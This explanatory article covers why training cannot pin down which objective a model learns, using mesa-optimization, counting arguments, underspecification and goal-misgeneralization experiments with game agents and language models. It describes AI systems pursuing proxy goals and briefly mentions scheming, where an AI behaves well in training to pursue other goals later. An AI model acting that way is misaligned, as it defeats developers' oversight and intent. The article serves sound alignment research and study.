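# Unidentifiability of the base objective as a cause of pseudo-alignment

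## How different objectives can fit the same training equally well

Developers of machine-learning systems choose a measure of success, and a training process adjusts the model until it scores well. The score depends on what the model does, and many different objectives can lead to the same actions in the situations that training covers. A high score therefore does not show which objective the finished model pursues, if it pursues one at all. This problem is called *unidentifiability*. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that it makes a system more likely to perform well throughout training while pursuing something other than what the training rewarded.

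### Base and mesa

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call such a training process the *base optimizer*, and the measure it optimizes, such as reward or negative loss, the *base objective*.

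Sometimes the model this search produces is also an optimizer. A network trained on mazes might contain a planning procedure that compares routes and picks the best. The paper calls such a model a *mesa-optimizer* (*mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*), and the objective it uses in its own search is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective or train a model to supply it, whereas the mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer happened to find that produced good scores.

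A trained model may be a mesa-optimizer, or it may consist of many tuned rules of thumb, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. Its objective can be ambiguous in either case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out that a model can act capably towards the wrong goal in a new situation without any internal search.

A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if it pursues the base objective in new situations as well as in training. It is *pseudo-aligned* if it performs well on the base objective in training while pursuing a different one. The paper's toy case is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns 1 point for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn exactly the same points, and the difference appears only when someone puts the agent in a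 maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. (Whether reaching doors was what the programmers really wanted is a separate matter, which the paper calls outer alignment.)

### What the score can tell apart

The relation between the two objectives fits on two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ],

where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, π for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and E for the average over training situations. In the second line, the mesa-optimizer chooses the policy that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. In the first line, the base optimizer chooses the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. Because O_mesa appears only in the second line, it affects the base optimizer's choice only through the policy. Two sets of parameters with different mesa-objectives but the same policy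 therefore get the same score on the base objective.

The formula simplifies by assuming that the mesa-optimizer plans perfectly and by leaving out the mild pressure that training often puts on a model's internals, such as a penalty on large weights. Hubinger and colleagues regard this kind of selection as very coarse.

It is now possible to say exactly which objectives training cannot separate from the base objective. They are the objectives O for which every policy that is optimal for O on the training distribution is also optimal for O_base there:

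argmax over π of E[ O(π) ] ⊆ argmax over π of E[ O_base(π) ].

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state this condition for a single training situation. They note that where it holds, training gives no signal against a *proxy objective*, an objective that differs from the base objective but agrees with it in training. Such a signal would come from a *distinguishing situation*, where pursuing the proxy scores worse than pursuing the base objective.

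Every policy that is optimal for the proxy must also be optimal for the base objective in training, but the reverse need not hold. A proxy may therefore be stricter than the base objective, for example by requiring one of two equally short routes to the door, and still belong to the set. An objective that values all outcomes equally does not belong, because standing still is optimal for it but earns nothing under the base objective. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so the practical set is larger than the formal one. A policy that fails only in a few rare situations may score well enough that training doesn't eliminate it.

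### Missing information, and information that selection does not use

An objective can fit the training for either of two reasons. The simpler one is that the environment lacks the information to rule it out. In the maze with red doors, even a complete record of the training would not show whether the points were for doors or for redness. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a case of a common problem in machine learning, that a dataset may not determine which concept its makers had in mind. They also argue that most of the objectives that fit will be wrong, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

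The other reason applies only to selection by output. The paper illustrates it with a button and a lamp. Pressing the button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. Suppose also that an episode lasts 100 seconds, that the agent can press the button once a second without losing points, and that each press produces one flash of the lamp, worth 1 point.

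An agent that maximizes button presses will press 100 times. The presses in seconds 1 to 90 produce flashes in seconds 11 to 100, and the last ten come too late to produce any, so it scores 90. An agent that maximizes flashes also presses in each of the first 90 seconds, may or may not press in the last ten, and also scores 90.

The two agents score the same only because pressing the button carries no penalty. If each press deducted a tenth of a point, an agent pursuing the base objective would stop after second 90 and score 90 − 9 = 81, while the button-presser would continue and score 90 − 10 = 80. Training would then slightly favor the agent pursuing the base objective.

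With free presses the scores are equal, and yet the training record does show what earns the points. During the first ten seconds the agent presses ten times and receives nothing. Points start to arrive in second 11, together with the light. A reward for pressing would have come at once, so the reward must be for the lamp. (Strictly, the record also fits a reward for having pressed ten seconds earlier. That candidate belongs with the red doors, because nothing in this environment excludes it.)

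None of this helps the base optimizer choose between the two agents. Their useful presses are the same and their points arrive at the same moments, so however a learning algorithm uses the timing, it won't count against either of them. The delay is evidence about the base objective, but the base optimizer selects between policies, and a policy doesn't show which objective produced it.

This would change if developers trained one component to predict the reward and then attached a planner of their own design. A predictor that expected a point at every press would be wrong ten times in the first ten seconds, and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss such a design and observe that it solves only part of the problem. Training still doesn't determine what the predictor will expect in situations outside the training data, and a predictor that had learned "pressed ten seconds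 ago" would make no errors for training to correct.

Suppose both agents are now in a room where a technician has disconnected the button and fitted a wall switch that lights the lamp immediately. Once the lamp-maximizer discovers this, it uses the switch and can earn up to 100 points. The button-maximizer presses the button 100 times, as competently as ever, and scores 0. Neither agent has changed since training, but the new room is a distinguishing situation, which their training never included.

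### Two cleaning robots

Proxies can easily arise from causal connections like the one between the button and the lamp, and these connections can run in either direction. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with two cleaning robots, both rewarded for clean floors.

One robot's mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping a dusty floor makes it clean, so pursuing the mesa-objective raises the base objective as a by-product. The paper's term for this is *side-effect alignment*, and the button-presser is another example. If the robot finds a way to make the floor dusty again, it will scatter the dust it has just swept up so that it has more to sweep.

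The other robot's mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, so the robot cleans the floor to collect it. This is *instrumental alignment*, in which achieving the base objective raises the mesa-objective. It lasts only while the floor is the best source of dust. If the robot finds a potted plant, it stops cleaning the floor because it can fill its vacuum cleaner faster with the soil.

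In the general case, some third factor raises both objectives during training, and the agent promotes that factor because it serves the agent's own objective. For example, reaching the red door satisfies both "door" and "red". In each case, the link between the two objectives depends on the training environment, so it can break in deployment even if the model stays the same.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

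Researchers had met a similar difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, such as that of a driver or a mouse in a maze, and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. Infinitely many reward functions may do so in a single environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divided the reasons for this into *representational* and *experimental* unidentifiability.

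Representational unidentifiability arises largely because rewards can be rescaled without changing an agent's decisions. For example, an agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states acts the same way in every possible environment as one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the same rewards after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward in this category, because it makes every behaviour optimal and so no amount of observation can rule it out. They consider representational unidentifiability superficial.

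Experimental unidentifiability, the serious kind, occurs when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in another environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid with walls always takes a shortest path to a square x. Its behaviour is consistent with only x being rewarding, but also with another square, y, carrying a smaller reward and the agent passing through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities. In one layout the agent's path shows that y has some reward, and in another the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. According to Langosco and colleagues, this ambiguity can lead a model to generalize to the wrong goal when the situations that separate the two objectives arise only after training.

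An experimenter who can design environments freely needs very few of them to identify the agent's objective. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and eliminates half the remaining states each round until it finds the best one. It finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for every other state, it offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. For 100 states and an error of one hundredth of the range from worst to best, the procedure takes about twenty experiments.

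Amin and Singh call such control over an agent's surroundings unrealistic. They also tested an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. Even the best single maze left an error of more than 5 in some state's reward, when the highest reward was 10. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found that an agent's behavior in sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant, if the agent keeps some randomness in its choices.

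Ambiguity about the objective is harmless as long as every candidate leads to the same result in use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and prove that a modest change in the environment can make the candidates lead to different results. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal chance. A reward of 1 in either room and a reward of 12 in A and −10 in B both average 1, so behaviour in this environment cannot distinguish them. If in deployment the action always leads to B, the first reward function values it at 1 and the second at −10. In general, wherever the effects of actions change, the learned reward for those actions can take any value. This result depends on letting the reward vary with where an action leads.

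### Where the comparison is only partial

Hubinger and colleagues expected solutions for mesa-optimizers to resemble those for reward learning, such as Amin and Singh's choice of varied environments. But inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the unknown reward of an existing agent, while developers training a model already know the base objective and want the model to pursue it. An extra environment gives an observer more information about a fixed agent, but in training it also changes the agent by penalizing objectives that do badly there. A constant reward, which no observer can rule out, is not much of a worry in training because an agent indifferent to every outcome has no reason to score well.

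The guarantees also assume that the environment is fully observable, that the agent maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design those environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), who list these assumptions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, think they are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, and one of their experiments suggests why. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid with a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed perfect play would have to conclude that the model valued the key, though the key may only have distracted it.

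*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models more cautiously, inferring a range of possible objectives instead of a single one. The range narrows as evidence comes in, and the method flags prompts unlike the earlier ones, where the inferred objective should not be trusted.

An AI's actions also depend on its beliefs, which may be unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned the effects of both. They construct two models of the underlying causes that both fit everything observed so far. When a second drug then fixes the patients' blood pressure, the first treatment succeeds with probability 0.2 and the second with 0.8 under one model, while the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. The AI's best choice therefore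 depends on which model it believes, even though its goal is the same, so an unexpected action in a new environment does not by itself prove that the objective was wrong.

Mistaken beliefs can also hide a wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a third cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that this belief is false. The two-line formula excludes this robot because it assumes a perfect planner, so more objectives may fit a real system's training than the formula allows.

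## What determines which fitting objective a model learns

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a model will probably learn a wrong objective, because training cannot distinguish the base objective from many others. A mesa-optimizer with any of those other objectives is pseudo-aligned, so they expect most mesa-optimizers that do well on the base objective to be pseudo-aligned. Writers on AI safety call this a *counting argument*.

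Even if most candidate objectives are wrong, concluding that the learned one is probably wrong requires an assumption about how likely training is to produce each candidate. A given lottery ticket will almost certainly lose because almost all tickets lose and the draw gives each the same chance. Gradient descent is not an equal-chance draw, and it may produce some objectives far more readily than others.

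### Counts and weights

The number of fitting objectives depends on what is treated as a single objective. In the maze with red doors, counting "reach a door" and "reach something red" as the two candidates suggests even odds. But "something red" can be split into "something red and rectangular", "something red and taller than the agent" and so on. Each split makes the base objective, "reach a door", look less likely, although the training hasn't changed.

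*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this difficulty to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point on a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each method treats different possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

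One reader objected that human-friendly goals make up a tiny share of an AI's possible goals under almost any way of dividing them up. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs.

For a trained model, the training process takes the place of the drawing method. Its *inductive bias* is whatever makes it more likely to produce one solution than another that fits the data equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that training favors simple objectives, and that the probability of learning a fitting objective is proportional to 2^-k, where k is the length of its shortest description in bits. Each extra bit halves the probability. If the base objective takes 50 bits and the only fitting proxy takes 40, the proxy is 2^10,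 or 1,024, times as likely, and training produces the base objective about once in a thousand runs.

If there are instead a thousand fitting proxies of 60 bits each, each has 1/1,024 of the base objective's weight. Together they have about 98% of that weight, so training produces the base objective in just over half of all runs. Counting alone would have given the base objective even odds against the one short proxy, and put the odds at a thousand to one in favor of the long ones. The number of proxies still matters, but only in combination with their weights. A million 60-bit proxies would outweigh the base objective by almost a thousand to one.

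### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize the counting argument by applying it to ordinary learning. They are responding to Joe Carlsmith's report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, but their objection is also relevant to the 2019 argument.

A network *overfits* if it gets the training examples right but does badly on other examples from the same source. To generalize, it has to compute something fairly specific, whereas an overfitting network may do almost anything on examples it has not seen. Belrose and Pope describe networks that learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and generalize, although a count of the possible functions suggests that nearly every trained network should overfit. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999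 possible sums, so the number of functions that answer all 992 correctly has about 430 million digits. The fraction of these functions that get even half of the test problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can overfit. They rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples, and these networks scored almost perfectly in training but below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. With ordinary training, networks scored 98.5% on the same task. Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments rely on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. They reject this rule in general, and therefore reject both arguments.

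In the discussion that followed, Hubinger replied that the calculation should have counted ways of implementing functions instead of functions, because a learning process searches through implementations and a simple function has many more of them than a complex one does. Suppose that a program must fill exactly 100 bits. A general rule for addition takes 40 of them, and the other 60 can hold anything because the program never uses them, so 2^60 programs follow the rule. A table of the training answers takes 90 bits, which leaves 10 to determine what happens on other problems, so at most 2^10 programs memorize. A program chosen at random from those that fit the training data would almost always follow the rule.

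This count reproduces the weighting of 2^-k, because a solution that needs k bits leaves the other 100 − k bits free, so it accounts for a fraction 2^-k of all programs. Steven Byrnes, another participant, called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". Belrose and Pope answer that neural networks are nothing like the idealized search through programs on which this reasoning relies. Hubinger would be happy to count a real network's parameter settings instead, but thinks nobody understands them well enough yet.

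In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how large a region of parameter space around a trained network behaves almost exactly as it does. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance that random parameters land in that region is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They also trained two image classifiers, one with an added reward for poor performance on held-out images. The classifier that generalized badly occupied the larger region for much of training but the smaller one by the end. This fits the idea that networks generalize because simple functions fill more of the parameter space, but they do not regard any specific version of that idea as confirmed.

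*Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?* (2022) proves that the volume of solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly shrinks exponentially, on average, as the training set grows. Their share of all fitting solutions also shrinks exponentially on average, provided that this share does not tend to be highest when the total volume is lowest.

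The theorem and the addition example both concern new examples from the same source as the training data. An agent that had memorized its routes would fail in a new maze, and there is good reason to expect that training won't produce such an agent. But the doors in the new maze are also red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks redness both generalize perfectly there. The success of neural networks at generalizing is therefore no reason to expect one rather than the other. Belrose and Pope also cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that performance in training predicts performance even on test sets that look fairly different. This finding is more relevant, but a test set can look different and still not distinguish the base objective from a proxy.

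Belrose and Pope also doubt that an agent has a precise inner goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where small black dots are usually flies, snapping at dots feeds a frog just as well, so natural selection can't favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope respond that talk of goals only describes patterns of behaviour, and that selection merely has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. This response works for the frog in its pond but doesn't help in a situation where the two goals would lead to different behaviour. A frog surrounded by black pellets either snaps at them or leaves them alone, whether or not it has a precise inner goal.

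Carlsmith thought the objection left something unexplained. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer and there is no other evidence, it seems reasonable to suspect them all equally, even though nobody picked the murderer at random. In his view, counting the fitting objectives is a way to reason under ignorance, and we should stop relying on it once we know which objectives training tends to produce.

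### Why training might prefer a proxy

Besides the number of proxies, Hubinger and colleagues describe biases that could favor them, beginning with simplicity. Because there are many proxies and only one base objective, they expect that several proxies will usually have shorter descriptions than the base objective, like the 40-bit proxy above. They use the example of evolution, where genetic fitness is the base objective and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. For humans to care about spreading their genes, their brains would have needed a built-in model of DNA, since early humans could not detect DNA with their senses. Food and pain are directly related to sensory input, so a brain that cares about them needs much less specification.

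Experiments support part of this argument. Work that Hubinger and colleagues cite found that neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without an explicit complexity penalty, and the volume measurements are consistent with this. But these experiments did not compare proxies with base objectives. If developers reward something simple, the base objective may be the shortest candidate. Belrose and Pope add that "simple" has several meanings, and that intuitions about which goal is simpler do not reliably predict which one a network will learn.

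A proxy can also save computation while the model is running. A model that pursues the base objective directly has to work out, in each situation, which of its options will serve that objective. Training can avoid this by giving the model a proxy that reliably correlates with the base objective, which leaves more computation for finding better plans. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should not stub its toe, this child would have to realize that doing so slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who cares about pain can reach the same conclusion much faster.

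The saving requires a fairly stable connection between the proxy and the base objective. It grows with the complexity of the environment, which also supplies more proxies. A penalty on running time might make mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, because searching takes time, but because of the saving, those that did arise would be more likely to pursue proxies. These claims rest on argument and an analogy with evolution that Hubinger and colleagues do not expect to withstand close scrutiny.

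Their remaining argument is that a model may acquire its parts in an order that favors proxies. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter to improve the score given the current values of the others, so it is unlikely to build a component before the components that make it useful exist. A robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors needs to predict how its actions lead to sweeping. A robot whose objective is clean floors must also know that sweeping makes floors clean, which is of no use until it can sweep. Training might therefore first produce a model that pursues proxies competently, and only later, if at all, a robustly aligned one. Hubinger and colleagues call this argument informal, and it assumes that the model's computation divides neatly into such parts. Experimenters could test it by saving copies of a model at several stages of training and putting each in a situation that distinguishes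 the two objectives.

### Models that score alike and behave differently

Researchers can repeat training to find out how much it leaves undetermined, even if they don't know which objectives it favors. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this for models that predict or classify in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data, and write F* for the set of these near-optimal predictors. Predictors in F* may behave very differently on other data. Because their scores barely differ, arbitrary details of training can determine which one the procedure returns.

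Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknown quantities: the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. In a population of N people, of whom S are susceptible and I infected, the number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D.

Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. We can therefore estimate this difference from early data, but not β and D separately. For example, a transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a duration of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day, and a transmission rate of 0.7 per day with a duration of 2 days gives the same growth rate, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In both cases infections double about every three and a half days.

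The epidemics then part ways. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), and solving the equations for that moment gives the infected share of the population as

peak = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

For the longer illness, βD is 3 and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. For the shorter one, βD is 1.4 and the peak is about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the model had exactly the right form and its parameters had true values. But the values gradient descent returned depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with other information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

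D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between training and deployment. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around lesions they consider cancerous, and one network for diagnosing skin cancer learned to rely heavily on the ink. The ink carries real information about the diagnosis, so the predictor that scores best in training has to use it, and repeating the training should reproduce the fault. With underspecification, a predictor that also works in deployment can score as well in training as any other, but the training procedure doesn't ensure that the model will learn it.

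To see how much this matters in practice, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the initial parameters. The resulting models classified 75.9% ± 0.11 of the ordinary test images correctly. The models were then tested on heavily distorted versions of those images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

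| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The evidence of underspecification is the spread in accuracy among the 50 models, not the drop in average accuracy, which affects all of them and so is not explained by the seed. Accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a model's accuracy on ordinary images was little help in predicting how well it would do on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet the spread was only about twice as large as on ordinary images.

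An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues on the language model BERT bears more directly on proxies. They trained BERT from scratch five times, then trained each copy twenty times, with different seeds, to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models matched human judgments about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". Across professions, these ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each job at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model. Models with nearly the same score therefore relied on gender to very different degrees.

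### From predictors to objectives

An image classifier does not pursue goals, so its errors on pixelated photographs are ordinary failures rather than competent pursuit of a different goal. But the result about selection still applies. When two objectives score equally well, either inductive bias or chance determines which one the model learns. In the maze, as in the epidemic, the correct solution is available and gets a perfect score. More training of the same kind would not help, because it would contain more red doors.

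Two 2025 studies of language models suggest how large the role of chance is. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs and found that models of the same size generally reached similar accuracy whatever the seed. Only two runs were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in training loss. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagree about the probabilities of the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. After an initial phase, the models quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. The smaller models never regained their earlier agreement. Models disagreed more on rare tokens than on common ones, and more on content words than on function words such as "the".

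Larger models reconverged faster, so as models grow, chance may matter less and inductive bias more. That bias could favor the wrong objective every time. If redness is much easier to learn than the shape of a door, 50 agents trained with 50 seeds may all learn to seek redness. They would behave alike in every new maze, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between seeds as a conservative indicator because retraining explores only part of F*. To detect a proxy that every run has learned, an experimenter has to test the agents in a maze where the doors are not red.

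## Game agents that learned the wrong goal, and training that separates the goals

Langosco and colleagues ran tests of this kind on agents that play video games. They trained neural networks on games in which pursuing a simple proxy earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal, then changed the games so that pursuing the proxy no longer achieved that goal. The agents kept their skills and used them to pursue the proxy. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system still acts capably in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for.

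An agent that gets stuck in a corner has also failed to generalize, but it has lost the ability to do anything useful. To distinguish this failure from pursuing the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable the path would be if it were only following fixed rules for reacting to the nearest square. In a 20 × 20 grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers generated these paths themselves. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the video games they inferred the goals from the agents' behavior.

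### Coins, mazes and keys

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end. The layouts varied, so memorizing a route would not have worked, but in every level going right earned as many points as going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

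The agent still picked up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. But varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner didn't change this, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner first is probably only a small detour when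 the cheese is never far from it.

In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on the line's position. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). If the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, this is goal misgeneralization.

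Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found that their preferences were more arbitrary than a general preference for colour over shape. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent that has learned to find its goal in the green grid can see a yellow gem on a black background but not a red line. Most of the agents preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Agents trained identically except for the random seed made different choices. An agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only about 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so the choice of grid doesn't fully explain the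 results.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as red crosses and black rings, then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. Unlike the earlier agents, these were influenced more by shape than by colour. Most had trained on two goals in succession, and features of the first goal continued to attract them after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. A single score per object for each agent predicted, with 89.7% accuracy, which object of an unseen pair that agent would choose more often. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from the agents' training history, using a model that tracks how a few underlying values change during training. Which proxy an agent follows thus seems to depend, in a partly predictable way, on details of the images,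 the network and the order of training.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a proxy that fitted the training less closely than the earlier ones. Their agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that the proxy was easier to learn because an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

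### One agent, two proxies

The CoinRun agent has an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

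They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an agent guided by the critic should have stopped there. But the actor went through the wall and kept moving right every time it got that far (n = 114). The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin". So even if a critic has learned the correct goal, the actor may not have.

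Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. An actor that moves right may be reacting to its inputs without planning, so the experiments don't show that a system that plans would learn a proxy goal in the same way.

### Beyond reward and games

Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term to any learned system that could achieve the intended goal in a new situation but whose behaviour fits a different goal. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's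 6?" before answering 8. Both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question, then answer" fitted all ten examples.

One of their game agents resembles the button-presser, because its rewards did contain the information needed to separate the goals. It earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no points. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were present almost throughout, so an agent that always put shields first did well. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include some time without monsters, behaved correctly.

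Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The same is true of CoinRun with a fixed coin.

### How many situations would training need?

Random coins and longer episodes both work by adding situations that distinguish the base objective from other objectives. Hubinger and colleagues had already written that, for every objective that is easier for training to reach than the base objective, such training must include a situation where the two disagree and the agent does better by following the base objective. They suggested finding these situations by *adversarial training*, which searches a very wide range of environments for ones that expose the model's faults.

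They also expected this to get exponentially harder as the base objective becomes more complex, if an objective's length in bits determines how easy it is to reach. There are about 2^k strings shorter than k bits, so a base objective of 50 bits could have around 10^15 shorter alternatives, and each extra bit doubles that number.

But one situation can rule out many objectives. A maze with a blue door and a red box counts against "reach something red", "reach something red and rectangular" and every other objective that sends the agent to the box. If each new situation eliminated half of the remaining rival objectives, 50 situations would be enough to eliminate all 10^15.

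Suppose a delivery robot should take the shortest route, with 20 exceptions, such as not crossing flower beds or going through a hospital ward. Leaving out one or more exceptions gives a shorter objective, and there are 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 ways to do so. Twenty situations, one for each exception, are enough to expose all of these shorter objectives, because each omits some exception and picks the wrong route in that exception's situation. Adding an exception roughly doubles the number of shorter objectives but requires only one more situation to expose them.

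Real proxies may not divide up so conveniently, and training still has to include the twenty situations. If nobody thinks of the hospital, or it comes up once in a million deliveries, the robot may never learn about it. According to Shah and colleagues, the main difficulty with diverse training data is that developers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment.

### Why rare situations may not be enough

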